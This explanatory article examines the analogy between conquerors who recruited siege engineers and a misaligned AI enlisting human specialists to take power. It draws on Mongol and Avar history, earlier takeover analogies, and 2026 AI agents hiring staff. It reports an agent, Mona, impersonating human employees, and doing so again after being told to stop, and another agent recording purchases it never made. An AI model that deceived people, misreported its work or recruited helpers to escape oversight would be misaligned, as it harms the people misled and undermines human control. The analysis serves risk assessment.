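# Siege engineers recruited by conquerors, as an analogy for AI systems enlisting human specialists

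## What is the comparison between siege engineers and an AI's human helpers?

The comparison between siege engineers and an AI's human helpers is an argument by historical analogy about whether artificial intelligence could take power from people. Several conquerors began their wars with armies that could win in open country but could not take a walled city. During the war they acquired the missing skill from engineers among the peoples they were fighting, as the Mongols did in northern China and the Avars did on the Byzantine frontier. The analogy puts an AI system in the conqueror's place. Such a system might plan and write very well but lack hands, laboratory experience and physical access to buildings. The question is whether it could get these things from people.

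A siege engineer designed, built and directed the machines that an army used against walls. According to the University of Washington's account of Chinese catapults, fifty men could throw a five-pound rock or bomb about 85 yards, and the largest machines needed 250 men to throw 125 pounds the same distance. Engineers working for the Mongols later redesigned the machine so that ten men could throw as much as 200 pounds, forty times the weight per man of the largest earlier machines. A commander needed someone who knew how to build a different machine to get that gain, because adding men to the crew could not have produced it.

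On the AI side, the comparison concerns a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Such a system need not be malicious. One that learned to raise a company's sales figures by fraud would qualify. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control that people can no longer take back. The most relevant systems here are AI agents, which take actions over many steps, such as sending messages, spending money or running programs. The comparison assumes that a misaligned agent exists and is working towards something people would stop if they understood it. Siege warfare offers no evidence about whether anyone will build such an agent, which is a separate dispute.

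### The argument and its two conclusions

The argument runs in four steps:

1. Some conquerors lacked a skill that they needed to complete their conquests.
2. They acquired it while the war was going on, from members of the peoples they were attacking.
3. So the initial lack did not stop them.
4. A misaligned AI that lacks physical or specialist skills might acquire them in the same way, from people.

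How much the argument claims depends on how "might" is read. It could mean only that an AI's lack of hands or practical skill doesn't guarantee safety, or it could mean that an AI in this position would probably succeed. Readers can easily slip from the weaker conclusion to the stronger one, because a vivid story of a city falling makes the outcome feel likely rather than merely possible.

The weak conclusion needs little evidence. It denies, roughly, that an attacker who starts without an essential skill always fails, and one real counterexample is enough to refute that claim. Strictly speaking, the counterexample refutes it only for human conquerors. But anyone who is reassured that an AI has no hands now needs to explain why its case differs from the conqueror's. It isn't enough to say that the AI can't do the work itself, since the conqueror couldn't either.

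The strong conclusion is a claim about how often such recruitment succeeds, so supporting it requires counting the failures as well as the successes. Suppose historians know of three conquerors who recruited engineers and then took the cities. If four had tried, the success rate was 75 per cent. If three hundred had tried, it was 1 per cent. The accounts of the three successes would be the same in both cases. Failures are also easier to miss, because when an army finds no engineers and goes home, historians have no conquest to explain. Even a complete count of human attempts would leave open whether an AI's attempt belongs in the same count.

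People who try to quantify AI risk run into this shortage. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) gave experts historical analogies to help them make estimates, but it warns that the documented examples are too few to show how often to expect attacks from AI systems. Direct evidence about AI doesn't yet fill the gap. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment, judged that AI systems were not yet capable of creating loss-of-control scenarios. According to Computer Weekly, it also found too little evidence to determine when or how they would become capable of doing so.

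### Four things an AI might lack

Saying that an AI "has no hands" combines four different things the AI lacks. An AI agent might, for example, have worked out on paper how to grow a particular cell culture.

The agent may lack practical know-how. Written protocols leave things out, partly because the people who write them forget details and partly because good technicians rely on some tacit knowledge, meaning skill gained by practice that they cannot fully put into words. A bread recipe, for example, tells the cook to knead until the dough is smooth and elastic. An experienced baker knows by touch when to stop, but if a beginner asks what she is feeling for, she will probably tell him to feel the dough himself. Similarly, a technician may be able to tell that a culture is about to fail without being able to fully explain how.

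An AI system may also lack a body where the work is done, so someone has to carry the flask to the incubator and notice the odd smell. Joshua Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that an agent overcomes this as soon as it hires somebody, because it can then use that person's five senses and their ability to drive a car, move objects and meet other people face to face. In his example, an agent has a hired courier check whether some food smells bad before continuing the delivery. Krook compares the agent to the mastermind of a heist film, who assembles a team of specialists and may be the only one who knows the whole plan.

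Human helpers can also give an AI access and authority, which technical skill alone doesn't provide. Without the right credentials, even a skilled helper can't buy from a supplier that sells only to registered laboratories or enter a building that requires a badge. Krook points out that an agent can hire through an online labour platform only after a user has given it credit card details or a login, and that the law treats AI as software or property, without legal personhood. An agent that wanted premises would therefore need a person or company to sign the lease, and that signer would need no technical skill.

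An AI also depends on people for its own upkeep, and *Against Coercion* (2026) bases an argument for peace on this dependence. Digital agents need the energy, microchips and mechanical parts that human infrastructure provides, so an AI that attacked human society without provocation would put its own power and supply chains at risk. The paper allows that an advanced system might eventually automate all physical operations with robots, but argues that until then, an AI that started a conflict would endanger itself.

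Of the four things an AI lacks (know-how, bodies, permission and upkeep), siege engineers mainly gave the conqueror know-how. He already had thousands of soldiers, and he needed little permission because his army gave him authority. He also did not depend on his enemies for survival. A steppe army was still dangerous without engineers, whereas an AI can do nothing without electricity. The history therefore best supports the claim that a lack of know-how need not be fatal. It offers very little evidence about upkeep, which takes whole industries rather than a few dozen experts.

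The AI's position might be easier than the conqueror's in one respect. A single laboratory technician has know-how, a body and an access badge, so one recruit can fill three of the four gaps. The analogy cannot be used to settle the practical question of whether such a person would agree to help, or would need to know whom the work was for.

### Earlier arguments from conquest

The best-developed argument from conquest to AI uses other conquerors. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) examined three campaigns of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he held Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, a city of more than 200,000 people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took the emperor hostage. By 1513, Afonso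 de Albuquerque had completed a plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

From these cases Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even when it has a minuscule share of the world's resources, starts with very little information, quarrels within its own ranks, and is only somewhat ahead of the other side in technology and cunning. He infers that a takeover by a small AI "isn't as implausible" as people sometimes think. He hedges even this weak conclusion, saying that he is no historian and that one set of case studies proves nothing about AI.

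In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo describes takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you", with each victory bringing allies for the next fight. He was arguing against the view that an AI starts in a laboratory with almost nothing and so needs godlike technology to outmatch the rest of the world combined. The conquest of Mexico fits his account well. By his count, the final assault on Tenochtitlan involved about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so the Spaniards made up at most little more than 1 per cent of the force.

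Readers objected that disease, more than cunning, explains the American cases. Smallpox and other Old World diseases killed people across the Americas who had no immunity to them. In Peru the epidemic arrived before Pizarro, killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir, and helped set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. The objectors also pointed out that European powers did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states were no better armed than the Aztecs or the Inca. They attributed the difference to immunity. If they are right, the lesson for AI is about pandemics and has little to do with strategy.

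In response to pushback from Matthew Barnett and others, Kokotajlo added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least". Later, after reading what he calls three giant history books, he withdrew the caveat and declared his original claims correct. His note withdrawing it gives no reasons, but the essay and the debate around it contain two. First, plague played no part in Afonso's success. Second, even if disease had removed nine-tenths of an empire of several million, hundreds of thousands of people would have remained against some 500 Spaniards. The objectors replied that a society's chain of command collapses when it loses nine people in ten, and that Afonso took ports without overthrowing the empires.

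This evidence doesn't settle the dispute. In Kokotajlo's timeline, Cortés had gained local allies and taken the Aztec emperor hostage before smallpox swept through Mexico, which suggests that his early success did not depend on the epidemic. Peru fits Kokotajlo's argument less well, since plague and civil war were both under way when Pizarro arrived. The only case without disease also had the smallest prize. The deciding question is whether local factions would have joined the Spaniards without an epidemic.

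The conquistadors also show how hard it is to estimate from such cases how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo anticipates the charge of cherry-picking. He argues that three conquerors from one small region within a few decades look like more than luck, and that he found Afonso only after predicting that a third case would turn up. That prediction is a fair test of whether more successes exist, but not of how many attempts failed, because someone who looks for similar stories will find successes. When a listener at the talk asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and then starved or died in other ways. He said that Cortés and Pizarro had nearly died too, and admitted that he did not know the full answer for the rest of the world. The one success rate in the written discussion of the talk is too uncertain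 to rely on, since it comes from a participant who recalled reading somewhere that India had been conquered 19 times in 21 attempts, "or something like that".

The conquistadors had better ships, armour and cannon, and their allies supplied the men they lacked. Siege engineers instead supplied a skill to conquerors who already had the men. The disease objection is therefore much weaker here, since an epidemic can weaken a garrison but doesn't provide the skill to build a catapult. A related worry is that engineers may have been available to the conqueror only because their own state was already divided or failing. In that case, the recruiting would deserve less of the credit than the disorder there.

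Other writers discuss an AI's human helpers without comparing it to a conqueror. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for example, argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists four ways an AI could get outside help: it could pay people, blackmail them, trick them, or simply ask. Recruitment, in this comparison, means getting a specialist's work in any of these ways. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI might use robots instead, and that a superintelligent one might need no more than "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab".

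Their own comparison is with crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. It adequately supports the weaker claim that a person who cannot leave a cell can still get things done outside. But a jailed boss usually has an organisation before he goes in, with money and a reputation for violence, and his subordinates know who is giving the orders. An AI that had just begun to act on its own might have none of these advantages. Siege engineers are a closer parallel in this respect, because conquerors obtained work from engineers they had no prior tie to, some of whom had good reason to hate them.

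Several similar analogies have been published. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the Chilean coup of 1973 as a precedent for sudden takeover. It concedes that people carried out the whole coup, but suggests that an AI agent might one day orchestrate something similar by remote coordination. An essay called *al-Mamluk Takeover* uses the Mamluks, slave soldiers who overthrew the masters who had trained them to obey. James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* collects dozens of such cases, including Cortés and Pizarro. It also mentions Genghis Khan, for unifying the steppe and building a fast, flexible army, but the passage omits the engineers who got him through city walls. No published work seems to develop the siege-engineer analogy at length, so its premises have not received the kind of public criticism that Kokotajlo's essay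 did.

Miller's catalogue also has a chapter on mercenaries, in which humanity is the ruler who hires a powerful outsider, and the AI is the Praetorian Guard that ends up choosing the emperor. In the siege-engineer comparison, the AI does the hiring, so it faces the employer's problems. One of Miller's examples is Carthage, which delayed and cut the wages of its foreign troops after the First Punic War and then spent several years fighting them for its survival. An AI that relied on recruited specialists would face similar risks, since they could leave, sell what they knew, or turn on it.

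## What did conquerors gain from the engineers they recruited?

Chinggis Khan and his heirs, the khagan (ruler) of the Avars, and the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II show what a recruited siege engineer was worth to a conqueror. For each, it helps to ask what the army could not do, how its commander found someone who could, how long he waited for results, and whether his own people ever learned the skill. The last question matters because a conqueror whose people never learn has to keep finding outsiders who are willing or can be forced to do the work.

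### The Mongols in China

When Chinggis Khan united the Mongol tribes in 1206, he had excellent mounted archers but few means of attacking walled cities. *Mongol Siege Warfare on the Banks of the Euphrates* (Raphael, 2009) describes how the Mongols came to accept that they needed a siege train. In a crude early attempt in 1209–10, they diverted a river to flood Zhongxing, the Xi Xia capital, and almost drowned themselves. Xi Xia did submit, so an army without engineers could still frighten a city into terms, but this method depended on having a river nearby and on a good deal of luck.

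In 1211 the Mongols invaded northern China, where the Jin dynasty ruled many walled cities. A Chinese officer named Chang Pa-tu was already supervising the Mongols' siege machines that year, and his successor, Hsueh T'a-la-hai, commanded both the machines and the navy. In *Deep Ditches and Well-built Walls*, a University of Calgary thesis, Pow (2012) dates the regular corps of siege specialists to 1214, when Ambughai became "Imperial Agent of Catapult Operators of all Circuits", with Chinese specialists under him.

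Some of these men were prisoners. Others came over by choice, because they disliked the Jin or thought Chinggis Khan the better leader. The Jin emperors were Jurchens from Manchuria whose ancestors had conquered northern China less than a century earlier. A Chinese engineer who changed sides was therefore exchanging one foreign ruler for another, and the Mongols didn't have to overcome much loyalty in him. This bears out the worry that engineers may be easy to recruit mainly where the state they serve is already divided.

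The Mongols could use the engineers' skills almost at once. According to Pow, an envoy from the Song, the Chinese dynasty that still held the south, reported by 1221 that the Mongols used ramps, catapults and siege towers. In a Persian history, Chinggis Khan has a corps of ten thousand catapult men. That number is probably too round to take literally, though it suggests that the corps had impressed people well outside China. Still, the Jin held out until 1234, twenty-three years after a Chinese officer first took charge of the machines. Engineers made it possible to take a city, but the Mongols had to take a large and populous country one city at a time.

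The Mongols also kept recruiting from northern China long after they had conquered it. Chinggis Khan's grandson Möngke conscripted blacksmiths, carpenters and gunpowder-makers there. In 1253, forty-two years after the invasion, his brother Hülegü was preparing to march on Persia and Iraq and sent there for a thousand households of catapult men, naphtha throwers and crossbowmen. If the Mongols had been teaching their own soldiers the trade, Hülegü should have been able to find many of his specialists among them.

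Conquerors who drafted experts did not always gain the use of their skills, or at least the sources don't always show it. Most historians agree that the Chinese used gunpowder, and Möngke had drafted men who made it. Yet Raphael points out that none of the major sources on Hülegü's expedition seems to imply any gunpowder technology. The chroniclers may have missed it, but a list of the experts a conqueror drafted is still weak evidence of what he could do with them.

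### New engineers for Xiangyang

Qubilai, Möngke's brother and successor, brought in specialists from the other end of the empire to help take Xiangyang, one of the last Song strongholds, on the Han river. In 1272 he asked his nephew Abagha, who ruled Persia, for two Muslim engineers who specialised in siege machines. The city fell in 1273, after a five-year siege, and within another two years Qubilai had set up a standing unit of Muslim soldiers and artisans.

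Chinese, Persian and Venetian accounts all say that engineers from the west built the decisive machines, but they disagree about who the engineers were. Marco Polo claimed a share of the credit. Raphael notes that only the official Chinese history of Qubilai's dynasty mentions the two Muslims sent to his court. They received great honour there, and the history gives each a biography. The names are therefore doubtful, but all three traditions support the use of foreigners, even though they disagree on nearly everything else.

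The newer machine was the counterweight catapult, in which a heavy weight replaces the men on the ropes. One reason to want it was that it needed fewer men. Another was that the rope-pulled kind was dangerous to use, according to an essay in the Russian collection *Тахиййат*. The essay puts that machine's range at only 33 yards, much less than the University of Washington does, while archers could shoot accurately and pierce armour at 50. On those figures, the crew worked well within range of enemy archers.

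However, Pow cites a Chinese envoy who reported that machines from the Islamic world had reached East Asia by 1236. If the envoy was right, by 1272 the Mongols had known of such machines for 36 years, yet they still sent to Persia for people who could build them. The later engineers may have brought a larger or better type. But sending for them is also what we would expect if most of the skill lay with the builders and couldn't be learned from a captured machine or a drawing.

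Pow argues that the Mongols chose to take artisans and engineers by force instead of developing technical skills among their own people. The record from 1211 to 1272 fits this, since every new draft of specialists described in the sources consists of outsiders. Chroniclers recorded officers and large levies, however, so a Mongol soldier who had picked up some carpentry from a Chinese crew would have left no trace. But Qubilai would have had less reason to write to his nephew for engineers if the Mongols had trained a corps of their own that could replace the foreigners.

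The Mongols did learn how to organise other people's skills. Allsen (2002), in *The Circulation of Military Technology in the Mongolian Empire*, describes how they rapidly turned Chinese and Korean seamanship into a navy, which was crucial in defeating the Song. He also cites the Persian historian Rashid al-Din on the empire's armourers. At first, officials attached bowyers, arrow-makers and swordsmiths to particular cities or gathered them in factories under the courts' direct supervision, and paid them, at least in principle, from provincial revenues. An empire that can do this has little reason to train its own craftsmen, and its dependence on outsiders is harmless as long as the supply continues.

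### Did the supply run out in Persia?

The Ilkhanate, the Mongol state that Hülegü founded in Persia, was at war from 1260 with the Mamluks, who ruled Egypt and Syria. Raphael follows its sieges of the Mamluk border strongholds up to 1312 and finds them increasingly unsuccessful. Yet in the forty years before the war, Mongol armies had besieged dozens of strongholds and cities whose defences were larger and more advanced than any in the Levant. One possible explanation is that the Ilkhans could no longer get Chinese siege experts. This is consistent with the dates, since a man of twenty who marched west with Hülegü in 1253 would have been nearly eighty by 1312.

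But Qubilai's request to Abagha counts strongly against a general shortage of engineers. Abagha sent siege engineers from Persia to China in 1272, the same year his own army failed to take al-Bira, a fortress on the Euphrates. It would be odd for him to lend his uncle two of his best engineers if he was losing sieges for lack of them. The newer machine, the counterweight catapult, also remained known in the Ilkhanate. Raphael notes an illustration of one in a manuscript made at Tabriz between 1306 and 1314. Chinese engineers may well have become scarce, but Persia had engineers of its own.

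The Mamluk army is a better explanation for the siege's failure in 1272. Sultan Baybars crossed the Euphrates and beat the force covering the siege, and the besiegers left. According to one Persian account that Raphael cites, the Mongols there outnumbered the Mamluks two to one. Even a well-built catapult could not have helped much once the men guarding it had fled. In China, the Mongols could usually keep relieving armies away, and at Xiangyang they did so for five years.

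Relief armies don't fully explain the decline either. When the Mongols attacked al-Bira again in 1275, they failed to take it even though Baybars, who heard the news at Damascus, did not reach the fortress. Distance may have mattered, since an army on a later campaign needed 48 days to march from al-Hilla in Iraq to al-Bira, and it ate food on the way that it could have used during the siege. The decline is therefore poor evidence that the Ilkhans suffered from losing their experts, and better evidence that engineers were useful only to an army that could stay in place long enough.

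### Busas and the Avars

The Avars were a steppe people who raided the Balkan provinces of the Byzantine Empire in the late sixth century. According to the Byzantine historian Theophylact Simocatta, they learned to build siege engines from a single prisoner in 587.

Busas was a soldier at Appiaria, a fort on the Danube, and was known for his courage. The Avars captured him while he was out hunting and threatened to kill him, but he persuaded them to ask for a ransom instead. They took him to the fort, where he begged the garrison to buy him back, listing the battles he had fought for them and showing them his scars. A man rumoured to be having an affair with Busas's wife persuaded the garrison to refuse. Busas then offered the Avars the fort in exchange for his life. He taught them to build a siege engine, because Theophylact says they knew nothing about such machines, and the fort soon fell.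 Afterwards, the Avars used the engine as a pattern and took a great many other cities without difficulty.

If this is true, it's the best recorded example supporting the strong reading of the analogy. One captive with a grievance supplies a missing skill within days or weeks, and the conqueror can then reproduce it without him.

McCotter (2003), in *Byzantines, Avars and the Introduction of the Trebuchet*, gives several reasons not to believe Theophylact's story. The Avars had taken eight towns the year before, so they evidently had some way of getting through walls. Byzantine literature is full of deserters and traitors who help an enemy into a town, and McCotter finds the whole sequence of capture, refused ransom and revenge very suspicious. Theophylact is also vague about the engine, since the key Greek verb could mean that it attacked "from on high", suggesting a siege tower, or "from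 afar", suggesting artillery.

McCotter argues that if it was artillery, it would have been the standard Byzantine kind, driven by twisted springs and hard for unskilled builders to make. The Avars may also have had catapults already. A collection of miracle stories about St Demetrius describes them attacking Thessalonica with rope-pulled stone-throwers, and McCotter prefers to date that siege to 586, the year before Busas was captured. Other scholars date it to 597, which would be compatible with Theophylact's claim that the Avars were ignorant in 587. The eight captured towns are therefore stronger evidence for McCotter's case than the siege of Thessalonica.

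Theophylact's own narrative gives a further reason for doubt. Right after the story of Busas, when the khagan has supposedly acquired the means to take cities easily, he fails to take four in a row. At Beroe, he gives up after great effort and accepts a small sum to leave. At Diocletianopolis, the defenders' catapults keep his men away from the wall. He then gives up at Philippopolis and has to abandon the siege of Adrianople when a Byzantine army arrives.

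McCotter allows that the story may have a basis in truth, and that captured Byzantine engineers may have passed on what they knew, willingly or under duress. This is much less than Theophylact claims. On this reading, Busas illustrates one way the Avars could have acquired the skill, but his story is not reliable evidence of how quickly or how well they learned.

McCotter mentions in a note a forced expert whose work clearly failed. In 663 the Arabs were besieging a Byzantine fortress called Silos, and a master carpenter agreed to build them a catapult big enough to take it if they spared his family. His first shot hit the gate without breaking it, and later shots fell shorter and shorter. The defenders fired back with their own catapult, and the stone smashed his machine and rolled on, killing several men. The story doesn't show whether the carpenter was incompetent, unlucky or quietly loyal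 to his own side, and the Arabs would have had trouble telling too.

### When can a conqueror copy the skill?

The Byzantines may also have learned from the Avars. McCotter thinks the Avars probably brought the rope-pulled catapult west from China and that the Byzantines copied it. The Byzantines already had more accurate spring-driven artillery, but it needed trained gunners and constant maintenance, especially in damp weather. The Avar machine at its simplest was a wooden frame and beam with one moving part. Builders could put it up during a siege, the crew only had to learn to pull together, and a larger version could throw stones heavy enough to damage a wall.

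McCotter suggests that the Byzantines could have copied such a simple device within about a year of first seeing it. He admits that the evidence is thin. It is mostly a report that Byzantine stones flew over a Persian fort in 587, which could mean that the crews were struggling with an unfamiliar machine or that they were bad shots. Still, a competent carpenter could plausibly copy a simple machine after looking at it, while a complicated one may be useless without the person who built it. How long a conqueror depends on a recruited engineer should therefore vary with the skill, so "siegecraft" is too broad a category for one answer.

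Orban, who cast cannon for Mehmed II, is the clearest case of a specialist who worked for pay, and his employers seem to have absorbed his skill. He was probably Hungarian, and he first offered his services to the Byzantine emperor, who could not afford to keep him. In 1452 he went over to Mehmed, who was preparing to attack Constantinople. The Byzantine historian Doukas says that a quarter of what Mehmed gave him would have kept him in the city. Within months Orban had cast several guns, including an enormous one that teams of oxen dragged from Adrianople to the walls, and Constantinople fell in May 1453. The Ottomans already had cannon and men who could make them, so Orban gave them bigger guns rather than a wholly new skill. That earlier experience may be why they could carry on without him. In 1464 a gunmaker named Munir Ali cast another giant bronze gun for the Ottomans, which still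 survives.

### What the engineers did not supply

A big siege needed far more labour than expertise. Mongol engineers dammed and diverted rivers and raised long earth ramparts, which took hundreds or even thousands of workers. The bombardment went on day and night, so the army needed many machines, a steady supply of stones and relays of crews. Prisoners taken in the surrounding country did much of this work. Pow describes how the Mongols drove them to gather stones and fill moats with earth, and even made them work the catapults. At Pereg, a moated village in Hungary where people from seventy villages had taken refuge, the Mongols stood behind Hungarians, Russians and Cumans (a steppe people they had conquered) and sent them in waves against the defences, which fell after eight days.

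A labour force of this size was harder to move across a continent than a few specialists. In the 1230s some members of the Mongol council wanted to send infantry from the conquered Jin lands to fight in the west. The minister Yelü Chucai objected that the change of water, food and climate would cause epidemics and that supplying such an army would be ruinous, and the council agreed with him. So the Mongols had to find labour wherever they were fighting, and people who had heard what happened to prisoners kept out of reach. When a Mongol army entered Croatia in 1242, the Croats fled into the forests and mountains. The Mongols' recruiting methods also drove away skilled workers. Large numbers of Russian armourers, saddlers and weapon-makers fled west after the conquest to avoid forced service.

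Defenders had engineers too. Pow reports that the Hungarian city of Székesfehérvár held out in 1242 largely because a garrison of westerners had built siege engines to protect it. How much a conqueror gains from an engineer therefore depends on how much expertise the defenders have kept and what they have built with it.

The Mongols had been using Chinese engineers for thirty years when they overran Hungary in 1241, but they left in 1242 and never conquered it. Pow's main argument is that they left primarily because Europe's defenders had built too many strongholds for them to take with the men and machines they had. The Mongols occupied twenty-nine Hungarian counties, where the chief castles were usually built of earth and timber. Six of those castles survived, five of them on high ground. The kingdom also had ten newer castles, built of stone on hilltops. Five of these were deep inside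 the occupied area, and all five survived.

Five castles are a small sample, however, and since they were all both stone and high up, nobody can say which feature saved them. A castle's survival also doesn't show how hard the Mongols tried to take it. Pow says they withdrew before seriously testing Europe's best fortifications, so his argument about those is an extrapolation. He is also arguing against several established explanations for the withdrawal, including the death of the Great Khan Ögödei in December 1241 and the limits of Hungarian pasture, and he acknowledges that no theory is close to general agreement. The Mongols had also taken very strong walls in China. Pow's case is most convincing on the number of castles, because an engineer who can take any one of them in a month is not much help if there are hundreds and the army has a year.

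### Victory usually came first

In nearly all these cases, the conqueror was already winning when the engineers began to work for him. The Mongols had Chinese prisoners because they had beaten Chinese armies, and the volunteers joined an invader who looked likely to win. By 1253, when Hülegü sent for his thousand households, his family had ruled all of northern China for nearly twenty years and could order them to move. Abagha could lend Qubilai two engineers because his father had conquered the country they worked in. If Busas existed, the khagan who captured him had taken eight towns the year before.

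Orban is the exception, since he came to Mehmed before the siege and nobody had captured him. But Mehmed had the revenue of a large state, bronze and a safe place to cast it, so he could outbid an emperor whose territory had shrunk to little more than one city.

Conquerors succeeded in recruiting engineers partly because they were already powerful, so this success was not an independent cause of their conquests. Earlier victories gave them access to experts, made their threats and promises believable, and protected the work while it went on. An AI that had won nothing yet would need some other way to get each of these advantages. Victory also helped conquerors survive bad hires. When the carpenter's catapult broke at Silos, the Arabs lost a machine and several men, but they still had an army.

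## Could an AI hire the specialists it needs?

An AI agent has no conquests behind it, but it can offer specialists money, as Mehmed II did when he hired the gunmaker Orban. Mehmed also had a treasury, officials who could act in his name, and a simple way to test whether a gun worked. An agent needs some equivalent of each. Several agents hired people for real jobs during 2026, and those cases show what the agents managed alone and what a person or company did for them.

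### Money, a name, an order and a check

Much of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that gives AI agents businesses to run. One agent, Luna, uses Anthropic's Claude models and manages Andon Market, a shop that opened on 1 April 2026. Another, Mona, uses Google's Gemini and manages a café in Stockholm that opened in mid-April.

Hiring takes money, and both agents started with money from their owner. Luna had $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) puts Mona's budget at a little over $21,000. The agents could also earn money. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona charged one customer $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up $317 to name a pastry after it for three months.

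Neither the café nor the shop covered its costs. The café took in $5,700 in roughly its first four weeks, but its budget fell to less than $5,000, with much of the money spent on setting up. The shop's balance fell to $61,186 in five months, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. An agent would need a source of funds, but it could keep them in cryptocurrency, because a program can control a wallet without a bank agreeing to open an account.

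The agent also needs an account or a legal identity, which Andon Labs mostly provided for Luna. The company signed the shop's lease, at $7,500 a month for three years, and formally employs everyone Luna hires. Krook's point that an agent gets onto freelance platforms through a user's card or login applies to these businesses too.

Mona still arranged contracts for electricity and internet and secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs explaining that the police's online service for seating permits didn't require BankID, the electronic ID people use in Sweden. When Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department, it posed as Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would reply faster to a human name. After being told to stop, it did this again under a different colleague's name. So where no proof of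 identity is required, an agent can apply without a legal identity or use someone else's name.

Describing the job is the part of hiring that suits a language model best. On RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people, an agent's account offered a 3D modeller $90 to design a shell for a robot. The post gave the dimensions and the positions of the screw mounts and camera holes, and 31 people applied. Descriptions go wrong when the agent hasn't seen the place it is describing. For the seating permit, Mona sketched a street it had never seen, and the police sent the sketch back.

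Finally, the agent has to check the result. RentAHuman asks the worker for proof that the job is done and holds the payment until the customer approves. Luna can ask the shop's staff for photographs. This works if a photograph is enough to show whether the job was done and the agent remembers what it ordered. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a purchasing agent called Vendo that Andon Labs tested on about 25 journalists at *Fortune*. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them, and then ordered everything the night before the event.

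### Hiring staff for a shop and a café

The agents did fairly well at finding and choosing people, though the skills they selected for were modest. Luna advertised on the jobs site Indeed and held about twenty video interviews of five to fifteen minutes each, with its camera off. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience, and hired two full-time workers. According to the Ukrainian site BZH, relaying a Bloomberg report, Luna also found painters for the shop through Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. Mona hired two baristas after rejecting applicants it judged underqualified for speciality coffee.

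Luna did worse at managing people. One of the shop's workers arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it. Andon Labs eventually prompted Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. In July another employee warned Luna of a half-hour delay and then opened the shop 91 minutes late, which Luna logged as "no issue". Luna was running on a different Claude model by then, so its failure to deal with the first worker's lateness was probably not specific to one model.

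A gift shop can survive such lapses, but an AI that needed a specialist to finish a difficult job by a certain date would have more trouble if it forgot its own deadlines. Developers are likely to improve AI memory, so it would be unwise to count on this weakness lasting.

Accounts differ on how much the agents did alone. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, says the businesses have no human decision-makers. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, gives a more cautious account, in which the agent makes most daily decisions without human input and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Andon Labs helped with harder tasks such as permits. The company also has an employee who is Luna's main human contact, and a monitoring system that alerts staff when Luna breaks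 its instructions. Petersson's description fits choosing stock and picking applicants, but not the dismissal, which went through human review.

The café also shows how an employer benefits from staff who know more than it does. In its first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. An expert could correct an AI's practical mistakes in the same way, but only if the expert knew roughly what the AI was trying to make. That knowledge increases exposure, the chance that a recruited person reveals the project or leads others to discover it.

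Clumsy management adds to the risk of exposure. Mona sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" when it needed to undo an order, and the baristas put its strangest purchases, including 6,000 napkins, on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them. Willison objects that suppliers and police officers never agreed to give their time to the experiment. People who feel their time was taken without their consent tend to talk about it, which would make it harder for any employer to keep a secret.

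### The RentAHuman marketplace

Andon Labs' agents hired people under the company's name. On RentAHuman, which the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched in February 2026, an agent can post a job directly. People list their location, skills and rates, and an agent can search the profiles, assign a task and release the payment. One early offer was $100 to stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, which reported the offer, called the site "probably just a gimmick".

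In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) report what they describe as the first measurement of such a market. On 20 February they downloaded all 303 publicly visible tasks, which dated back to 5 February. The site's identifier for each poster depends on how the post arrived. People had posted 204 of the tasks through the ordinary website, or at least through a web browser. The other 99 (32.7 per cent) came through programmatic channels, which let software post without anyone filling in a form. Some of these used a standard designed to connect AI models to outside tools.

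The median price was $25 per worker, after the researchers excluded two joke offers of about a million dollars. More than a third of the tasks paid less than $10. Applicants were plentiful, with a median of 29 applications per task.

The researchers also read all the posts separately and compared their judgements on which ones looked abusive. They found fraud, impersonation, the gathering of information about people and places, and fake engagement on social media. Their six classes of abuse add up to 35 posts, but they count 51 in their test of screening rules, so the number of abusive posts is uncertain even within this sample. Seven simple rules, most of them based on telltale wording, would have flagged 52 posts with only one false alarm. The researchers saw no sign that the site was screening posts at the time, and they admit that a careful poster could reword a request to get past such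 rules.

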